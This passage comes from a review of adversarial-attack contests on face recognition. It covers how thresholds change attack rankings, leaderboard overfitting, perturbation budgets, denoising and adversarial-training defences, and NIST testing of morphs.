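| Impersonation B | 0.35 on 80 pairs, 0.20 on 20 | 80% | 0% |
| Evasion C | 0.25 on 50 pairs, 0.45 on 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Evasion D | 0.35 on 80 pairs, 0.45 on 20 | 0% | 80% |

B ranks above A at the lower threshold, and C ranks above D. Both pairs switch order at the higher threshold, although the images are the same in both columns.

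*Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) studies software that disguises faces and reports results at three thresholds. A success in this paper appears to mean a match, as in impersonation. The results below are for ArcFace, which the attacker also used as the surrogate. PGD and Frank-Wolfe are gradient attacks, and Gabor adds a striped texture.

| False match rate | PGD, L-infinity | Frank-Wolfe | Gabor |
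|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 84.6% | 82.7% | 33.1% |
| 0.01% | 75.7% | 72.1% | 20.7% |
| 0.001% | 42.5% | 37.4% | 6.2% |

The ranking stays the same here, but the gaps between attacks change considerably. PGD succeeds 2.6 times as often as Gabor at the loosest threshold and nearly seven times as often at the strictest. Its lead over Frank-Wolfe grows from 1.9 percentage points to 5.1. The two gradient attacks might count as tied in a contest at the loosest threshold, but PGD would clearly win at the strictest.

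When organisers rank models instead of attacks, a badly chosen threshold can make a poor model look robust. At IJCB, a low attack success rate made one weak entry look robust. Organisers can prevent this by setting each model's threshold to give the same false match rate on unaltered pairs, and reporting how many genuine pairs each model then rejects. They could also publish the similarity score for every attacked pair, so that operators can recalculate the ranking at the threshold they use.

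### Fitting an attack to the leaderboard

When a leaderboard returns a score after each submission, entrants can improve their position without finding a better attack, partly through luck. Suppose the leaderboard uses 100 pairs, and an entrant submits 35 versions of an attack, each of which would succeed 60% of the time in the long run. Each score has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points. If the errors in the scores are independent, the best of the 35 will score about 70% on average, but that version would score around 60% on new pairs. The second stage of the 2021 unrestricted contest allowed each team about 35 submissions.

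Entrants can also adapt an attack to a particular target. Ryan Reeves did this in MLSEC when he found image dimensions that sharply raised the model's confidence. A setting like that may work on any photograph sent to the same system but on no other system. Testing the attack on new pairs wouldn't reveal this limitation, because it would succeed on them too. The organisers need to test it on other models to find out whether it works more widely.

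| Remedy | What it deals with | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh pairs | Lucky versions, and images tuned one at a time | The attack may suit only one target |
| Held-back models | Attacks that suit only one target | The held-back models may be too similar to the practice model |
| Query limits | Slow search through the leaderboard | Entrants may use several accounts |

Teams in the 2017 contest could enter three optional development rounds, which used 1,000 photographs that the organisers had released at the start. The final round used the 5,000 secret photographs. A team could therefore adjust its attack to official scores only three times, and none of those scores came from the final photographs.

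Organisers can test attacks on fresh pairs of faces only if entrants submit programs, as they did in 2017. In MLSEC, entrants submitted finished images, which the organisers could not apply to new faces. Zhang and Sun propose a secret random seed that has a similar purpose for fixed test sets.

Held-back models should differ in architecture and training from the one entrants practise on, because attacks transfer more easily between closely related networks. They should also use a different face detector, given how much success rates fell when only the detector changed.

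A query limit changes what the contest measures. Some real services let a customer submit many photographs, and a contest with a strict limit would underestimate the danger to them. Organisers could instead record every query and publish each attack's success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 queries. This would reward attacks that succeed early without excluding those that need more queries. Organisers could also round the leaderboard scores, for example to the nearest five percentage points, so that entrants cannot tell whether a tiny change helped.

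### Whether a limit on visible change matches real threats

Most of the attack contests limit how much an entrant may alter a photograph, usually to keep the change hard to see. Chen, Mao and colleagues removed the pixel limit in 2021, arguing that real attackers have no reason to respect one.

*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) concludes from a survey that visible, easy-to-perform attacks threaten commercial systems more than invisible ones do. But a survey records opinions, so it cannot show which attacks criminals use.

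Adversa AI calls stealthiness a key characteristic of successful real-world attacks, but it offers no evidence for this, and its own contest accepted images with another person's face pasted in. The study of face detectors has a better reason to keep changes small. It concerns people who want to post pictures of themselves without software recognising them, and they are unlikely to want visible damage to their photographs.

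People who disagree about whether a competition should limit visible changes often have different attackers in mind. If a login service checks photographs automatically, there may be nobody looking at them, so an attacker can use a visible patch with little risk. A border guard watching travellers approach a camera would notice the same patch immediately. Someone altering holiday pictures to protect them from face recognition needs a change that friends don't notice. A limit on visible change is realistic for the border and the holiday pictures, but probably too strict for the login service.

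Even if small changes are unrealistic, a fair contest needs the same limit on the size of changes for every attack. TIP-IM's limit was 50% larger than the other two attacks' limit, so it is unclear how much the method contributed to its higher success rates. The 2017 organisers avoided this problem by clipping oversized changes. Tremoço and colleagues state no limit for the IJCB attacks, so the success of the visible grid and bit-flipping attacks does not establish that visible attacks are stronger for the same amount of change.

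A common budget can be large, though. Organisers could let every entrant cover the same share of the face with a patch in any colours, and ask human judges whether the photograph still shows the original person. That would allow conspicuous attacks but rule out pasting in the target's face.

Tong and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on the kind of change, so no single budget can cover every threat. Zhang and Sun recommend testing each kind of change separately. In their example, an evaluator might let glasses cover 5% or 10% of the image and let lens distortion bend the face by 10 or 15 degrees, then report four results. A contest could likewise publish four separate rankings. An operator with cameras in a staffed building could then look at the rankings for small changes, and one who runs an unattended login could look at those for large changes.

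## Whether these attacks have led to more robust models

Developers can use an attack from a contest to make a face recognition system safer by training the recognition network on it, building a filter that removes its noise, or building a detector that rejects altered images. Operators can also use it to choose between models before they deploy one. The best-documented early case is a filter for ordinary photographs.

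### The filter that won in 2017

TSAIL, the Tsinghua team that won both attack tracks of the 2017 NIPS contest, also came first among the 107 teams in the defence track. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) describe its method in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. A denoiser is a neural network that estimates the noise in an image and subtracts it before the classifier sees the image. The team first trained one to restore the original pixels. With $x$ the original photograph, $x'$ the altered one and $D$ the denoiser, it minimised

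$$\lVert D(x') - x \rVert_1$$

This defense removed most of the noise but did not help against attacks that used the classifier's gradients. At an L-infinity limit of 16, the average pixel error fell from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy also fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining noise grew from layer to layer until it changed the classifier's prediction.

The team therefore compared the two images inside the classifier instead:

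$$\lVert f_l(D(x')) - f_l(x) \rVert_1$$

Here $f_l$ is the output of a late layer $l$ of the classifier, which stays fixed while the denoiser learns. Suppose one denoiser leaves a lot of noise that doesn't affect the classification, and another leaves a little noise that changes it. The second denoiser scores better under the pixel formula, but the first scores better under the new formula. In fact, the images from the new denoiser contained more pixel noise than the attacked images did.

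Liao and colleagues trained it on 210,000 altered images made from 30,000 photographs. The table gives accuracy at a limit of 16 for the version that compares raw category scores.

| Defence | Unaltered images | Attacks on the classifier that ignore the filter | Attacks computed on an unrelated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Pixel denoiser | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
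| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| New denoiser | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |

The new denoiser lowered accuracy on unaltered images by half a percentage point. When trained on only 750 of the 1,000 categories, it still raised accuracy under attack on the other 250 from 15.3% to 65.7%, so it had learned something about the noise itself.

For the contest, the team collected 14 kinds of attack, mostly iterated attacks on ensembles of networks, the same approach it used in its own winning attacks. It trained a separate denoiser for each of four networks and averaged their outputs. This is good evidence that knowledge of attacks helped the team build a defence that worked in the contest. However, the denoisers don't fully explain the defence's success, because two of the four networks had already received ensemble adversarial training.

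### An attacker who knows about the filter

In the contest, all the attacks had to finish before any defence ran, so no attacker could respond to the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018) removed that protection in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. They treated the denoiser and the classifier as a single network and looked for

$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} J\big(f(D(x')), y\big)$$

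The denoiser has usable gradients and no random parts, so the standard white-box attack, PGD, worked without modification. At an L-infinity limit of 4, the smallest in the contest, it reduced accuracy to 0%. It could also make the classifier pick any chosen category 100% of the time.

Liao and colleagues had reported white-box tests of their own, but the attacker in those tests knew the classifier and ignored the denoiser. They concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be a better name for such attacks. Athalye and Carlini consider security against oblivious attackers useless in practice, since any serious attacker would allow for a possible defence. Liao and colleagues based their priorities on the fact that attackers rarely have full access to a deployed system. Athalye and Carlini reply that, in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box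 ones too.

The 2017 result therefore shows that training on known attacks protected the classifier against similar attacks, but only when the attackers could not study the defence. Athalye and Carlini tested the released denoiser and give no separate result for the contest entry, which used four networks. The most damaging attack in the contest had already cut that entry's accuracy to 11.8%.

### Adversarial training for embeddings

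Adversarial training changes the recognition network itself. Take a photograph $a$, another photograph $p$ of the same person, and a photograph $n$ of someone else. An ordinary training method, the triplet loss, asks that $a$ be more similar to $p$ than to $n$ by some margin $\mu$. The adversarial version asks for this even after the worst allowed alteration of $a$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(a,p,n)}\Big[\max_{a' \in B(a)} \max\big(0,\ s_\theta(a', n) - s_\theta(a', p) + \mu\big)\Big]$$

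The network's parameters are $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training photographs. The maximum over $a'$ represents the attacker's search, and the minimum over $\theta$ represents the developer's training.

Suppose the margin is 0.20, and the unaltered photograph has a similarity of 0.70 to the right person and 0.10 to the stranger. The loss is zero, so training on these photographs doesn't change the network. An attack changes the similarities to 0.35 and 0.30. The loss is now 0.30 − 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.15, and the next training step adjusts the network to increase the altered photograph's similarity to the right person.

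The formula also explains why organisers hope that stronger attacks will lead to more robust models. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so developers approximate it with an attack. If that attack is weak, the network learns to resist images that are much less harmful than the worst ones.

The same formula also makes the network less accurate. For example, two people may differ mainly in fine skin texture, which separates their photographs by 6 units of pixel value. An attacker who may change each value by 8 can make one person's texture look like the other's. The training therefore penalises the network for relying on texture, so it confuses the two people even when nobody is attacking. Yang and colleagues measured such a drop in accuracy in the RobFR tests. Developers can reduce the drop by mixing the adversarial loss with the loss on unaltered photographs, but this makes the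 network somewhat less robust.

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* also notes that adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training, and that a network resistant to the attacks it trained on can remain vulnerable to other kinds.

### Strong attacks are too slow to train on

The time problem matters for contests because the best attacks are often the slowest. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to train face networks to resist edits that change a person's apparent age, pose or lighting. The strongest existing attack of this type, DiffPrivate, takes about 79 seconds per photograph. They went through their training set of 52,269 pairs eight times. Altering one photograph per pair on each pass would require about 418,000 attacks, which would take a single graphics processor (GPU) more than a year with DiffPrivate.

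They therefore built a faster attack, BoundStyle. It converts the photograph into the internal code $l$ of an image generator $G$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ to that code:

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \beta} s\big(G(l + \delta),\ r\big)$$

As before, $r$ is another photograph of the same person, and $\beta$ limits how much the face may change. BoundStyle takes about 8 seconds at full strength, with 30 steps. Training at that setting would have taken around 40 days on one GPU, so Shapira and colleagues used only three steps during training. They added a two-step pixel attack to the edited images. For one of their two networks, a ResNet, they gave unaltered photographs 35% of the weight in the loss. Training took four days on eight GPUs, after about nine GPU-days of preparation.

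The table shows how often the ResNet still matched genuine pairs when the attacker had full access to it.

| Photographs | Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | None | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| LFW | BoundStyle, $\beta = 2$ | 70.8% | 84.3% |
| LFW | BoundStyle, $\beta = 3$ | 39.5% | 50.7% |
| LFW | DiffPrivate, highest limit | 33.8% | 47.2% |
| VGG-Face | None | 100.0% | 100.0% |
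| VGG-Face | BoundStyle, $\beta = 2$ | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| VGG-Face | BoundStyle, $\beta = 3$ | 34.6% | 35.3% |
| VGG-Face | DiffPrivate, highest limit | 17.4% | 18.1% |

Training on a weak attack helped against a stronger one, and on LFW it also helped against DiffPrivate, an attack not used in training. On VGG-Face the benefit nearly disappeared at the highest limits, but these are less important because people also have trouble recognising the faces there.

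The network apparently lost no accuracy on unaltered photographs, but the test was so easy that it would not show a small loss. It used 216 LFW pairs, so the difference between 99.1% and 99.5% is a single pair. The threshold also allowed a false match rate of 1%, which is very loose for border control or banking.

As in 2017, the gain depended heavily on what the attacker knew. Against DiffPrivate at its highest limit on LFW, the other network, a RepVGG, matched 38.0% of pairs without the defence. With the defence, it matched 88.9% if the attacker had computed the images on the undefended network, but 50.0% if the attacker could see the defended one. A contest that tested only attackers who couldn't see the defended network would have measured a gain of 51 percentage points instead of 12.

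This is fairly good evidence that adversarial training can make face networks more robust. It only weakly supports the value of contests, because Shapira and colleagues designed their own attack for the training and needed it to be fast more than they needed it to be as strong as possible.

### How a newer attack changes the picture

The transfer attack by Zhou and colleagues, presented at CVPR in 2025, is useful for judging adversarial training because they ran it against both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Their method, Diverse Parameters Augmentation (DPA), gets many surrogates out of one published network:

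1. The attacker trains the published network further, with a new classification layer, because developers often release only the part that produces embeddings.
2. The attacker also trains a second copy from random starting values.
3. Both runs last 35 epochs, or passes through the training data, and the attacker saves a copy about every five epochs. With the original network, this gives at least 15 surrogates.
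4. At each step of the attack, small changes to the surrogates' internal values make them harder to fool. The image then has to work against these more difficult versions.

The last step changes an internal value $\omega$ in the direction that increases the attacker's loss $L$ from the previous step:

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\omega L$$

The factor $\eta$ is only 0.0008 because larger changes damage the surrogate. With MobileFace as the starting network, the plain attack fooled four adversarially trained networks 5.2% of the time on average. The extra surrogates raised this to 32.9%, and the internal changes raised it to 59.0%.

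The next table compares DPA with DI, the input diversity attack from 2018. Both were impersonation attacks that started from IR152, with an L-infinity limit of 10, and targeted people in CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity portraits.

| Target network | DI, ordinary | DI, adversarially trained | DPA, ordinary | DPA, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 57.6% | 20.5% | 98.0% | 61.5% |
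| FaceNet | 27.6% | 8.5% | 82.4% | 27.6% |
| MobileFace | 27.0% | 10.8% | 95.1% | 52.8% |

Adversarial training helped against both attacks. For IRSE50, it lowered the success rate by 37.1 percentage points under DI and by 36.5 under DPA. However, DPA succeeded about as often against the adversarially trained IRSE50 and FaceNet as DI did against the ordinary versions, and almost twice as often for MobileFace. Attackers who switched from DI to DPA would therefore succeed about as often as they did before the adversarial training, or more often.

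Zhou and colleagues compare the networks without reporting how many genuine pairs each one rejects at its threshold. A network that recognises people poorly can resist impersonation because it accepts few pairs, so part of the apparent protection could come from lost accuracy.

The DPA paper presents the attack as a way to expose weaknesses and strengthen models, but it reports no network trained on the attack's images. Such training would take far more computation than StyleAT. Each DPA image needs 200 steps on at least 15 surrogates, or at least 3,000 gradient calculations, compared with five for each training image in StyleAT. DPA has so far improved the measurement of robustness, but whether it can make models more robust is an open question.

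### Filters and detectors for faces

Filters have done less well on faces than the 2017 result might suggest. Shapira and colleagues tested compression, blurring and several other simple filters against attackers who did not know about them. The best filter raised the share of matched pairs by 31.5 percentage points against DiffPrivate but by only 6.0 against BoundStyle. DiffPrivate adds faint noise along with its visible edits, and a filter can remove the noise. BoundStyle changes the face itself, so there is little noise to remove. DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, raised the share by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6.0 against BoundStyle.

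Filters can also damage genuine photographs. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* describes a remedy that combines detection with filtering. A detector picks out suspicious images, and the system filters only those. If the detector works, the system rejects fewer genuine users.

Detection provides the most direct evidence that attacks from a face contest can help defenders. At IJCB 2025, BioLab's winning detector, trained on the organisers' training attacks, caught nearly all the altered images in a test that included new kinds of attack. This result is limited, as the denoiser's was, because the attackers had no chance to adapt to the detector.

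Complete systems often already contain another detector, an anti-spoofing model that looks for masks, printed photographs and screens. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025), these models also stop a substantial number of adversarial examples. Attacks on a recognition network alone therefore look more dangerous than they would be in practice, which is why the paper attacks both models.

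Even a perfect detector would not be enough because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, it can show that someone edited a photograph but not who is in it. Many edits, such as beauty filters, are harmless, and a system that rejected all edited photographs would turn away many honest users.

### From attackers to defenders

Niklas Bunzel and Lukas Graner came third as attackers in the 2022 MLSEC face contest and, with Nicholas Göller, won the resilience track at IJCB in 2025. Their experience attacking models may have helped them protect one, but these two results are not enough to establish that.

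Bunzel and Graner's attack work in 2022 may be linked to their later defence. *Face Pasting Attack* (Bunzel and Graner, 2022) also describes a PGD transfer attack that used an Inception-ResNet trained on the VGGFace2 photographs as the surrogate. It failed, with an average confidence of 0.0037 in the target person and a maximum of 0.22. Three years later, they defended a network of the same family, trained on different photographs. They had therefore worked with this type of network before, but it is a common choice, even for people with no experience of attacks.

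The team's two results are otherwise unconnected. Their successful attack in 2022 pasted one person's face onto another's photograph. Their 2025 defence, a Gaussian blur, would leave most of a pasted face intact, and the 2025 contest included no pasting attacks. Blurring was also an old defence by then, and Tremoço and colleagues attribute much of the team's success to a network that was already accurate on unaltered faces.

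Only three teams took part in the resilience track, so a team chosen at random would have had a one in three chance of winning. Showing that attack experience makes better defenders would require comparing many teams with and without it, and allowing for differences in general skill. A more modest conclusion is that contests attract people who go on working in the field, which could help defence in ways that rankings don't measure.

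### What buyers can find out before deployment

An operator can also become safer without any new defence, by choosing the more robust of two models. Strong attacks help with this choice because they can show differences that weaker attacks miss. In the table above, FaceNet and MobileFace look almost equally robust under DI, at 27.6% and 27.0%, but FaceNet does noticeably better under DPA, at 82.4% compared with 95.1%. The order might change with a different surrogate, so a buyer would need results from several attacks.

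Buyers do not get such results from the best-known public tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly measures the accuracy of commercial face recognition algorithms. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* covers NIST's October and November 2026 updates, which included algorithms from 38 developers. The results below are for the best algorithm on each kind of photograph.

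| Photographs compared | False match rate | Genuine pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% |
| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in a million | 0.14% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in a million | 0.28% |
| Kiosk photograph and border photograph | 1 in a million | 3.72% |

None of these four sets consists of photographs that someone altered to fool a model. Tremoço and colleagues likewise wrote in 2025 that NIST's face evaluations include tests with fake faces shown to a camera but do not explicitly address adversarial machine learning. Vendors may privately run tests with altered photographs. Outside researchers, including those behind TALFW and RobFR, have tested a few commercial services this way, but only in occasional studies.

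A ranking based only on accuracy may discourage vendors from using adversarial training, because buyers would see any loss of accuracy but not the gain in robustness. On the visa photographs, the leading developers' scores differ by hundredths of a percentage point. If the best algorithm lost one percentage point of accuracy in becoming more robust, it would reject 1.14% of genuine travellers instead of 0.14%, about eight times as many.

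NIST's thresholds also make it hard to apply the academic results to deployed systems. A false match rate of one in a million is 1,000 times stricter than the rate Zhou and colleagues used and 10,000 times stricter than the rate Shapira and colleagues used, so their success rates would not apply at that threshold.

Biometric Update advises buyers to ask for results on the photographs most similar to their own and to tie the contract to the exact version of the algorithm that NIST tested. Buyers could make the same demands for attack tests, specifying the set of attacks, a fixed attack budget and the threshold they use themselves.

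### Better accuracy has not stopped morphs

NIST does test one kind of deliberately altered photograph, the morph, which blends two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. In *SYN-MAD 2022* (2022), a report on a morph-detection contest, two recognition models matched the morph to both people in over 90% of cases in most tests, even at strict thresholds.

Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports on a 2026 talk by Mei Ngan of NIST. She showed results for five leading developers, Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC. Over seven years, their algorithms had become much better at recognising genuine pairs, but their resistance to morphs had improved little, if at all.

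A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the morph's embedding lies halfway between those of two people whose similarity to each other is $s$. Its similarity to each of them is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + s}{2}}$$

For two strangers with $s = 0.2$, the morph's similarity to each is 0.77. A better model might separate the strangers completely, with $s = 0$, but the morph would still have a similarity of 0.71 to both. Differences between real photographs of the same person lower these values, but they start far above thresholds such as 0.3 or 0.4. Ngan suggested that work on telling twins apart might also solve the morphing problem, since telling twins apart requires a model to reject faces that are very close but not the same.

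NIST's finding shows that a more accurate algorithm isn't necessarily harder to deceive, and RobFR's tests on academic models suggest the same. But NIST's finding doesn't measure how well today's commercial algorithms would resist the attacks from the contests, because morphs are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. A forger can make one without using a model.

Detectors have made more progress on morphs than recognition algorithms have. Ngan cited a leading detector that compares the suspect photograph with a second one of the traveller. It catches about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine photograph in 100. If one passport application in 10,000 contained a morph, staff would investigate about 100 honest applicants for every morph submitted. Ngan proposed running such detectors in the background at first and checking the flagged cases afterwards.

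Detectors that see only the suspect photograph still struggle with new types of morph. NIST keeps adding types to its test as they appear, so developers cannot rely on recognising the old ones. It recently added two based on diffusion models. The same approach would suit adversarial examples, with NIST running a regular test on secret images and adding new attacks as researchers publish them.
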